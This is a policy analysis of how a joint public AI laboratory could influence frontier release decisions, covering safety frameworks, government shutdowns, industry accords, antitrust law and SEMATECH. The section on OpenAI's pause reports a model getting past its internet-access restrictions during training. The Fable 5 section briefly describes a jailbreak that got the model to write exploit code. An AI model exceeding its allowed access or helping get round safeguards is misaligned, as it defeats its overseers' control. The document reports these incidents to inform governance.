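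Advising governments is slow, but companies cannot ignore a law as they can ignore a report. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, drafted the safety rules in the EU's Code of Practice, and OpenAI then wrote a framework to match them. OpenAI also acknowledges the influence of international risk-management standards such as ISO 42001. The laboratory would most need to persuade the US government, and might have some industry support there. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company wanted Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on what models can do.

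### The Seoul commitments

Since 2024, companies and the American government have made most of the decisions that affected releases, usually based on evidence from companies. The Seoul commitments, made at a summit in May 2024, were an attempt to make those decisions more predictable. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, and four more joined later.

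Each framework had to define the thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below those thresholds. The British and South Korean governments hosted the summit but had no power to enforce the promise. Each company chose its own thresholds and decided what evidence to use. It had to explain any role outsiders played in assessing the risks, but it did not have to involve them.

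Most companies kept the promise to publish, though not all on time. In 2025, METR counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories, and xAI had only a draft when the deadline passed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all written their first frameworks before they signed, so the commitments probably had more effect on companies that had not yet written one.

It is harder to tell whether companies would keep the promise to hold back a dangerous model. In its report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) said that it would soon update its framework. The April 2025 update allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That exception is understandable in a competitive market, but it weakens the promise when people would most need to rely on it. Google published its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after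 making the model available, and 60 British parliamentarians accused it of breaking the Seoul commitments.

Still, the history of safety frameworks is the best evidence that an outside research body can change how companies make release decisions. METR, then called ARC Evals, helped Anthropic develop the first framework in 2023. Other developers wrote their own, the Seoul summit spread the practice, and California and the EU later made it compulsory. METR had no legal power and built no frontier models, but it had a useful idea and Anthropic was willing to try it.

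### Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available and would give access only to selected partners, for defensive work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use a model widely. Staff received an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. In Anthropic's tests, the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

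Anthropic withheld the model even though its published safety framework would have let it sell it. The company had concluded in its assessment under the framework that catastrophic risks remained low. The decision reflects better on Anthropic's judgement than on its rules, and it limits what a joint laboratory could achieve by getting a better test into a company's framework. The people in charge may pay more attention to an alarming result that nobody had planned for.

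Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to several outside bodies, including government organisations, and used their findings in its overall risk assessment, but it attributes the restricted release to its own tests. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. This gave the public an independent reason to believe the company, but the evaluation came out after the announcement, too late to influence the original decision.

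Anthropic then widened access in stages. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws by early June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations to join. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison, who was not a partner, thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

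The model also changed government policy. Andrea Miotti, one of the people behind MAGIC, writes in Persuasion that Mythos had broken into almost all of the National Security Agency's classified systems within hours, according to the agency's head. Miotti says this led the Trump administration to order voluntary reviews of models before release. The break-in seems to have moved the government faster than years of reports. A joint laboratory could produce similar demonstrations of danger if it had early access to the models.

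### The Fable 5 shutdown

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for trusted partners. Three days later, the American government ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched them off for everyone.

The published evidence for the order is weak, though most of what is known about it comes from Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. The method came from researchers at Amazon, who had used it to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws and write code to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that every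 model it tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code.

AISI and the American government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but this did not prevent the shutdown. Government researchers had more influence over how the shutdown ended. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, although it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

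Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the commerce secretary said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. For at least a few weeks, the US government had something close to a licensing system, though no law had established one.

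The dispute also exposed a gap that a joint laboratory could fill. Developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a "jailbreak" is, meaning a method of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic is now drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
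- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack;
- how easily someone could discover it.

Amazon's method would probably score low on the first two, because weaker models could do the same work and the method unlocked little else. It might score high on the others, since it mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. If officials had adopted such a scale beforehand, they would have had a good reason to examine the evidence before ordering a shutdown. A laboratory with no products could maintain the scale with less suspicion of bias than companies scoring their own models, but governments would still have to agree to use it.

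### The White House accord

The voluntary accord of 29 September 2026 followed a summer in which several companies' models had broken into outside systems. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of protection. Each company should have:

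1. internal controls on its models during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also checks them;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

None of these steps requires a company to delay a release after a bad audit. The accord also has no penalties and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and planned to name about ten people to oversee it.

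Companies had already promised outside checks. In 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised the Biden administration internal and external security tests before release, VentureBeat reported. The accord goes further in some ways, because it covers training and calls for outside checks of the company's controls as well as its models.

No research body appears to have had a formal part in the accord, but it created more work for them. OpenAI's November agreements with outside assessors are meant partly to meet the accord's terms. According to ITPro, METR will make two assessments of the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers find faults in models during training. A joint laboratory could offer to do similar work, and public funding would make it less dependent on pleasing the companies it audited. It could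 also help write the missing standards, but it would have to start before the signatories, who have agreed to meet regularly to set their own, had established theirs.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's pause from 20 September to 1 October affected training, evaluation and some internal use, but affected any release only indirectly. The company itself decided to pause after one of its models got past restrictions on internet access. OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. It first stopped the training run involved, then extended the pause to its other most capable models.

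OpenAI would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and carrying out further attacks on its own defences. It also decided not to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. This was a costly response to a single incident, and a better example of restraint than any company's promise in Seoul.

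METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported on 23 October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. By then, training had been running again for three weeks. The findings suggest that outsiders should look for weaknesses before a restart as well as after it, though they do not prove that OpenAI restarted too early, because it had blocked internet access during frontier training. A joint laboratory could keep a team ready to do these checks, and a company might agree to wait a few days for its report. Such a team would fit naturally into OpenAI's process, which now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release.

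### If the laboratory publishes what a company withheld

A public laboratory that trained its own models would also have to decide when to release them, and a bad decision could undo a company's good one. Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at finding software flaws, withholds it from the public, and lets 50 organisations use it for defence. They find 10,000 serious flaws and fix half of the remaining ones every three months. After six months 2,500 are left, and after a year 625.

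Suppose a public laboratory finishes an equally capable model in the sixth month and publishes the weights because its founders promised open science. Attackers can then use the model to search for the 2,500 flaws that nobody has fixed. If the laboratory had waited until the end of the year, only a quarter as many would have remained.

Teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests would not solve the problem, because anyone with the weights can train it to stop refusing. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share an underlying model, and Anthropic considered Fable 5 safe for general use because of its stronger safeguards. Some of those come from training, but others are separate filters and monitoring that run on the company's servers. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate misuse. Someone who downloaded the weights could run the model without the server-side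 protections, so publishing Fable 5's weights would have been very close to publishing Mythos 5.

The company would probably be less willing to wait next time. It gave up sales so that others could repair their software, and a publicly funded rival cut the repair period short. It might release its next model immediately, since somebody else would soon publish a similar one anyway.

However, the laboratory's decision might do little harm if an equally capable open-weight model was about to appear anyway. Open-weight models are only a few months behind the best closed models at hacking, so another developer might have published an equal model in the seventh month, with about 2,000 flaws still unfixed. By publishing a month earlier, the laboratory would have exposed about 500 more, but it would also have given the model to defenders outside the company's 50 partners, such as small hospitals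 and local governments. The danger therefore depends on what else is available at the time, which a laboratory bound by a general promise of openness could not take into account.

### Open science and restriction

Publishing the model would help science because other researchers could check the laboratory's claims, study the model's internal workings and build on it without asking permission. Taxpayers would have paid for the model, and could reasonably object if only a few officials and companies could use it.

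The Fable 5 shutdown added a political reason. Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that if frontier AI becomes decisive, countries will either own such a system or be at the mercy of those who do. No government can switch off a model that people everywhere have already downloaded. According to TechCentral, Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues more broadly that security comes from wide access instead of technological barriers.

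Wide access to a model can improve security when defenders outnumber attackers and can fix problems quickly. These conditions sometimes hold in software, where a company can send out a repair overnight, but mostly not in biology, where a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. A laboratory that withholds a model by mistake can still publish it the next year, but it cannot take back a model it has already published.

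The laboratory could provide much of the benefit of openness without publishing the model's weights. It could publish its tests, safety methods and results, and let outside researchers run experiments on its computers. It could also keep copies of the model in several countries to protect members from a foreign shutdown, but each copy would increase the risk of theft. If each site had an independent 2% chance each year of having the weights stolen, the annual chance of at least one theft would be about 6% with three sites and 33% with 20. A few well-guarded copies would probably give members most of the independence that many copies would, at much lower risk.

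The laboratory should therefore have its own release rule. Its member governments would have to write it, because no company's safety framework would cover a public body and the AI Act might not either. The rule should cover at least these points:

- Testers should measure what the model can do with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them.
- They should compare it with the best open-weight model already available, to find out how much publication would add to the danger.
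- If a developer is withholding a similar model, the laboratory should ask what the developer found and how long the repairs will take.
- People who did not build the model should decide whether to release it, and publishing the weights should require more votes than offering the model through an API.
- The same review should apply to detailed training methods, because a competent developer could use them to build the model again.

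For a model whose main danger is hacking, the rule could set a date for reconsidering the release decision, since the danger from known software flaws falls as people fix them. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, restrictions should last until better defences exist.

The founders should agree on all this before the first large training run. Once a model exists, the researchers will want to publish their work and the governments will want results for their money, so new restrictions will be much harder to agree on.

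## Why companies would join or resist

Every kind of joint laboratory needs something from the frontier developers. A safety research laboratory needs access to their models, a public competitor has to hire from the same small group of experts, and a merged laboratory requires the companies to give up their own frontier work. Governments could compel some of this by law, but the companies will agree to the rest only if they expect to be better off.

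### What a company could gain or lose

Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle to a CERN for AI is that nobody has a detailed plan that fits the interests of companies and countries. He gives four reasons why a company might join one anyway:

- **Protection.** Working with governments on safety and security might stop them from regulating the company out of existence or nationalising it.
- **Revenue.** Governments would spend money on chips, energy and secure buildings.
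- **Prestige.** A company could become a national champion and later an international one.
- **Conviction.** Its leaders might simply think the project is right, as some business leaders have in wars and pandemics.

Companies would join an international laboratory for protection only if they expected something worse outside it. In September 2026 President Trump rejected calls for regulation and said that strong rules would drive AI companies into "oblivion and bankruptcy", according to AP's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026). A company that expected his opposition to last had little reason to join for protection. But the same administration had forced Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 in June, and a company that fears a similar order might give up some freedom in exchange for a predictable procedure.

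Prestige is valuable to companies because it helps them recruit researchers, who are scarce. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is Anthropic's own account, but it suggests that refusing to join a respected safety laboratory could make hiring harder.

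Conviction is the hardest motive for outsiders to judge. Brundage left OpenAI partly to change his incentives, so he evidently thinks that working for a company can affect what seems right to someone.

A company could also gain computing time, safety methods that others had paid for, and assurance that its rivals would slow down when it did. That assurance is probably the most valuable of the three to a leading developer. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that slows down alone can't be sure of keeping that advantage.

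A company would have to weigh these gains against the risk to its trade secrets. Chatham House notes that researchers may need to copy a model to design good tests for it, and that copying could hurt the developer's business and spread the model before anyone had tested it properly. The company might also lose its lead, and its home government might forbid it to share a model with foreign researchers.

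*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the American law firm Holland & Knight, lists other legal problems with a joint slowdown, including directors' duties to shareholders and the division of liability. Some of these would also affect a joint laboratory. If a guardrail designed by the laboratory failed at one company, the victims might sue the company, the laboratory or both. The laboratory's founders would need to agree on who would pay damages before any company installed the guardrail.

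### Leaders, followers and suppliers

#### Leading developers

Public computing time and contracts are worth relatively little to the leading companies. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). But it still needs a great deal of outside money. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) reports an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter. Investors cover such losses because they expect future growth, so a promise to share technology or delay model releases could make them less willing to keep investing.

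Anthropic is in a stronger position. It has had two profitable quarters in a row and has told investors that its potential market is worth more than $30 trillion, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). Its ownership also gives it more freedom. Under its plan for a stock-market listing, a company owned by the seven co-founders would hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything, and a trust whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock would elect most of the board (Fortune, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

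Anthropic's founders could therefore take the company into a joint laboratory even if most other shareholders objected. Those shareholders could still sell, which would lower the value of employees' shares and make it more expensive for the company to raise money.

#### Followers

Mistral has more to gain from shared computing power and less to lose from shared secrets. *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that investors valued Mistral at €21 billion in September 2026 and that it plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argues that the owner of a closed model decides its price, how it may be used and which versions stay available. A laboratory that gave European companies chips and training methods would help Mistral escape dependence on those owners.

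A public laboratory with its own models might take Mistral's customers and researchers, and a merged project with the exclusive right to build frontier models would end Mistral's plans to build them. Mistral also has a reason to stay out of any joint slowdown. If the leaders are a year ahead and spend six months on safety, Mistral could halve the gap by continuing to develop its models.

#### Chip and cloud suppliers

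Suppliers such as Nvidia earn money whoever wins. Nvidia had revenue of $115.8 billion in one quarter of 2026, about 93% of it from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Brundage thinks a joint project could open new markets for Nvidia. The United States can now either block the sale of Nvidia's best chips to a country it distrusts or allow it and rely on the buyer's written promise. If joint research produced reliable location trackers and tamper protection, the government might allow some sales it now forbids.

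But a joint project would also be a more demanding customer. According to Brundage, many AI companies would like chips that keep a whole model encrypted while it runs, but none can insist on them because they are all desperate for Nvidia's chips. Governments and companies could insist on this feature if they bought together. An agreement to limit training runs might also reduce chip orders, whereas Forethought's plan for much larger runs would increase them.

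Cloud companies have mixed interests. Amazon could sell computing time to a joint laboratory, but it has also invested in Anthropic and would lose if Anthropic's growth slowed.

| | Leading developers | Followers | Chip and cloud suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main gain | Rivals slow down too | Chips and methods they could not afford | Government orders and possibly new export markets |
| Main cost | Lead and trade secrets | Competition from the laboratory, or a ban on frontier work | Stronger buyers, and perhaps fewer orders |
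| Easiest laboratory to accept | One that studies safety alongside them | One that shares computing power | One that buys a lot of equipment |

### A contract for three companies

Companies might all favour a joint project and still not join. For example, suppose three companies can each contribute at a cost of 3, and each contribution gives all three a benefit of 2, including the contributor. If k companies contribute, each contributor gets 2k − 3 and each company that stays out gets 2k. Each company gets 3 if all contribute and nothing if none do, but whatever the others do, a company is better off by 1 if it stays out.

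| Other companies contributing | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 2 |
| Two | 3 | 4 |

If all three companies contribute, each gets 3. But a company does better by 1 if it stays out, whatever the others do, because it gives up 3 by contributing and gets back only 2. If each follows its own interest, nobody contributes and everyone gets 0.

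An assurance contract can change this because it binds each signer only once enough others have signed. If the contract requires all three signatures, a company that refuses gets 0 because the contract fails. If it signs and the others do too, it gets 3. Signing is also safe, since a company that signs alone owes nothing.

The contract works less well if two signatures are enough. Once two companies have signed, the third can stay out and collect 4 while each signer gets 1. Every company would like to be the third, so they may all wait. Suppose they decide at the same moment, and each signs with probability q. A company gains 1 by signing if exactly one of the others signs, which has probability 2q(1 − q), and loses 1 if both others sign, which has probability q². The expected gain and loss are equal when q is 2/3, and the contract then fails about 26% of the time.

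Requiring every frontier developer to sign the contract avoids this problem but lets any one of them block the project. Even a company that supports the project can threaten to withhold its signature until it gets better terms. The contract might therefore never take effect.

Governments could make the two-signature contract work by offering a benefit only to signers, such as a public contract or early access to safety results. If that benefit were worth more than 1, the third company would get more than 4 by joining. This approach suits followers best, because such a benefit is more likely to matter to Mistral than to OpenAI.

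#### Companies outside the contract

If a fourth developer cannot or will not sign, and takes customers worth x from each signer, a signer gets 3 − x. Even the contract with three signatures is then worth signing only if x is less than 3.

Companies that join shared safety research probably lose almost nothing to competitors that stay out. An outsider that adopts the published methods does not take anyone's customers by doing so, and its models may become safer. Companies that join a joint slowdown could lose a great deal, because outsiders can sell better models while the signers wait. A slowdown therefore needs nearly every strong competitor to sign, or some control over the chips that outsiders use, while a research laboratory can start with a few members.

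#### One per cent at a time

Brundage would combine conditional promises with gradual pooling. In his example, company A gives 1% of its computing power to the joint project, company B gives 1%, company A then gives 3%, and so on. He hopes no single step would then expose a company to major commercial risk.

In the three-company example, each contribution could be split into ten steps, each costing the contributor 0.3 and giving every company 0.2. A company that goes first loses only 0.1 if nobody follows. When everyone contributes, each company gains 0.3 per step. A company that skips one step gains an extra 0.1, but if the others stop in response, it forgoes 0.3 at every later step, so skipping any step before the last would leave it worse off. If everyone knows which step is the last, they all have a reason to skip it. Skipping the step before then puts no future gains at risk, so they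 have a reason to skip that one too, and the same reasoning extends back to the first step. The project would be more stable if it had no fixed final step.

Gradual pooling works better for computing power than for trade secrets. If Company B breaks its word, Company A can take back its 3% of computing power the next month, but it cannot take back a training method it has disclosed. The third step of Brundage's plan, in which companies combine their secrets, would therefore need a firm contract before anyone disclosed anything important. A slowdown is partly reversible, since a company can resume work at any time but may have fallen behind.

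Companies also have to know whether the others are keeping their promises. Secret training runs are harder to see than contributions of computing power. Amodei considers evaluators inside the companies key to checking any promise about pacing. A joint laboratory could employ those evaluators, which would give even a company that wanted nothing else from the laboratory a reason to let them in.

### Antitrust law

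Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But when competitors agree to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, courts generally condemn the agreement without hearing any justification. A promise by several developers to slow down could count as restricting output.

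Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, considers four ways in which developers might pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

- Each company decides alone, perhaps under public pressure. The risk is small, because there is no agreement.
- The companies sign a contract to pause together. The risk is considerable, and a court might condemn the contract outright.
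- Each company makes a separate agreement with the same auditor, and pauses if the auditor reports a failure at any of them. This is still risky, but independent and objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason.
- A law requires the pause. Obeying it would not violate antitrust law.

A joint laboratory could act as the auditor in the third arrangement, which would strengthen the companies' legal case without guaranteeing that it would succeed. A laboratory that only did research would face much less legal risk. Holland & Knight distinguish between agreeing to slow down collectively and agreeing to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable, and expect a court to view the two very differently.

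The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust liability. If the partners register their project, courts must apply the rule of reason, and successful plaintiffs recover only their actual damages instead of triple that amount. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for AI companies. The US antitrust authorities also used to publish guidance describing some collaborations they would normally not challenge, including research ventures. The Biden administration withdrew that guidance, a decision that ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) criticizes, and the authorities were consulting on a replacement in May 2026.

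#### The slowdown lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They said the companies had agreed to slow down when Amodei published his essay on 12 September and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it the same day. They argued that the slowdown would make paid subscriptions less valuable. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their central claim that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

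Public statements of support may not amount to an agreement, and Felstead notes that courts have refused to treat competitors' similar behaviour as illegal without one. But the damages could be large enough to worry a board. If a court found that a slowdown had cost 50 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the damages would be $600 million, and the companies would owe $1.8 billion once that was tripled.

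Amodei asked the government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. According to AP, Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption. Both could be right, since a binding slowdown is legally very risky but much useful safety work carries little risk.

Even with a waiver from the White House or the Justice Department, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring antitrust cases over a joint slowdown. The White House accord, which Mascellino describes as voluntary, would not stop such cases. Only Congress could reliably protect companies from them. Companies would also need to consider European law, which exempts many joint research agreements but generally not those between competitors with more than 25% of the relevant market.

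Some critics doubt that the companies need an antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The companies' past cooperation gives the critics some support. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, already pays for outside safety research and lets members share information. Antitrust law evidently did not stop this work, so a company that cites it to explain refusing to join a research laboratory deserves scepticism.

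### SEMATECH

In 1987, when Japanese companies were taking their markets, 14 American chip makers, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded a joint laboratory called SEMATECH in Austin, Texas. Each paid 1% of its chip sales every year, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The Defense Department added about $100 million a year, roughly half the budget. Members also lent SEMATECH more than half of its 400 or so technical staff, usually for six months to two and a half years.

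OpenAI would pay about $500 million a year at SEMATECH's basic rate of 1% of sales. That would fund a lot of safety research but cover only a small part of a frontier laboratory's costs.

#### What rivals would share

SEMATECH's founders had planned to develop manufacturing processes together. But members were reluctant to reveal their best processes to one another, so SEMATECH put more of its money into helping suppliers make better equipment, which every member could buy. This disappointed some members. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992, and Harris left the next year.

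The chip makers in SEMATECH cooperated most easily on tools that they all needed and none of them sold. The equivalents in AI might include tests for dangerous capabilities, secure data centres, auditing software and a common scale for jailbreaks. Training methods are more like the manufacturing processes that SEMATECH's members kept to themselves. This history suggests that AI companies might join a safety laboratory but resist a merger, although a company that feared a catastrophe might share more than a chip maker that feared only Japanese competition.

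SEMATECH had antitrust protection because it registered under the 1984 version of the cooperative research law. It also avoided the activities with the most antitrust risk, since it sold no chips and let members spend as much as they liked on their own research. No court has had to decide whether the same law would protect AI companies that agreed to develop models more slowly.

#### What Irwin and Klenow measured

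In *High-Tech R&D Subsidies* (1996), the economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow compared research spending by SEMATECH's members with that of other American chip companies to test two possible effects of the consortium. If SEMATECH had made members pay for useful research that each would otherwise have left to others, their total research spending should have risen. If it had let them share results and stop repeating one another's work, their spending should have fallen.

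SEMATECH members' R&D spending fell by about 9%, or a combined $300 million a year. Irwin and Klenow concluded that the consortium had mainly reduced duplication. This suggests that members got more research for each dollar, but it weakens the case for the federal subsidy, since companies that save money by sharing research should be willing to pay for the consortium themselves. SEMATECH's members did carry on without federal money after 1996.

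The study measured spending, so it could not directly show how much the members had learned. Members and non-members may also have differed in ways that affected the result. Still, governments should expect something similar in AI. Suppose five developers spend $200 million each on safety research, and a joint laboratory with $150 million of public money leads them to cut this by 9%. Total spending would rise by only $60 million. The cut would be fine if the companies had stopped duplicating each other's tests, but much worse if they had dismissed people who knew their newest models. The laboratory could ask members to keep their own safety spending above an agreed level.

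### What company leaders have said and done

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. Taken literally, this promise could lead OpenAI to give up its own frontier work to assist a joint laboratory.

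The promise was still in the charter when Felstead analysed it in November 2025, but OpenAI had set no criteria for deciding which projects qualified. Felstead adds that assisting a rival would require an agreement with it, which might break antitrust law. There is no public sign that OpenAI has applied the promise to a competitor, even though Anthropic, which presents itself as safety-conscious, has overtaken it by some measures. Unless OpenAI defines the terms, a joint laboratory should not count on its help.

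In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year. Altman and Brockman's November 2026 proposal develops the second idea. The first idea seems to have had no comparable follow-up.

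Hassabis has moved in the same direction. In early 2025 he called for a "CERN for AGI", an international research collaboration to make the last steps towards AGI as safe as possible, along with a body like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects. But his detailed plan, in 2026, was for a standards body. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed that idea, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. At both companies, the leaders mentioned a joint project in general terms and later wrote detailed plans that would leave them in charge of their own models. They may have decided these plans were more realistic, but the plans also suit their interests better.

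#### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

The strongest support for coordination came from employees. In July 2026, 1,171 people at frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Meta AI's chief scientist. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

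The signatories did not ask for a pause or a joint laboratory, and signing did not commit their employers to anything. They disagreed about what should follow. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

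The companies' replies were more guarded. OpenAI hoped to contribute to work led by the American government, and Anthropic was glad to see broad agreement. Gold reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, gave the best reason to think the letter mattered when he said it helped to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. A company will spend months negotiating an assurance contract only if it believes that the others might sign, and the letter made that easier to believe.

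Some companies have since made sacrifices. OpenAI paused training in September, and Anthropic has adopted its 14-day waiting period and let evaluators in. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. But the companies designed these steps themselves and can reverse them. None has publicly committed a fixed share of its computing power to a laboratory it does not control, which would be a much better test of whether it wants such a laboratory.

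### Influence as the price of joining

Companies might also join to shape the laboratory from inside. Brundage lists this as a reason for countries to take part and says it applies to companies too. A developer with a seat on the board could steer research towards its own problems, weaken a proposed test or learn what its rivals had disclosed. Brundage adds that a member with a secret AI project could use its vote to slow the joint project while its own caught up.

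Karpf makes a related objection to letting the industry set its own pace. Even if Amodei's concern is genuine, Anthropic is winning the race and has a commercial interest in how it continues. A slowdown agreed now would help keep the leading companies ahead. An international laboratory would have the same effect if its founding companies decided which research was too dangerous for newcomers.

Chatham House worries that large technology companies could capture a CERN for AI, because they have more money and expertise than any public body. It sees CERN's council as a possible safeguard, because a company would have to win over delegates from many countries. This safeguard would be weaker in AI, because the few countries with frontier developers might defend them in the council.

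Hoos and Irgens, who lead the research network Cairne, want a stricter rule under which the laboratory would take only public funding, like CERN. A company that pays for a fifth of a laboratory can influence it without a vote, because the director knows the laboratory would lose that money if the company left.

Companies could influence the laboratory even if it were entirely publicly funded, because it would still need their permission to study unreleased models, and many of its researchers would have worked for them or hope to do so later. The laboratory could reduce this influence by publishing its access agreements, barring staff from evaluating a recent employer's models, and getting its right of access from a law instead of a contract.

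Governments can more easily refuse companies' money if the laboratory is less expensive. The European Future AI Initiative relies on industrial partners for €800 million over five years, which its seven founding governments could replace by paying about €23 million a year each. A laboratory on the scale CFG proposed would cost €10–12 billion a year, and few governments would pay for that without asking industry to contribute.
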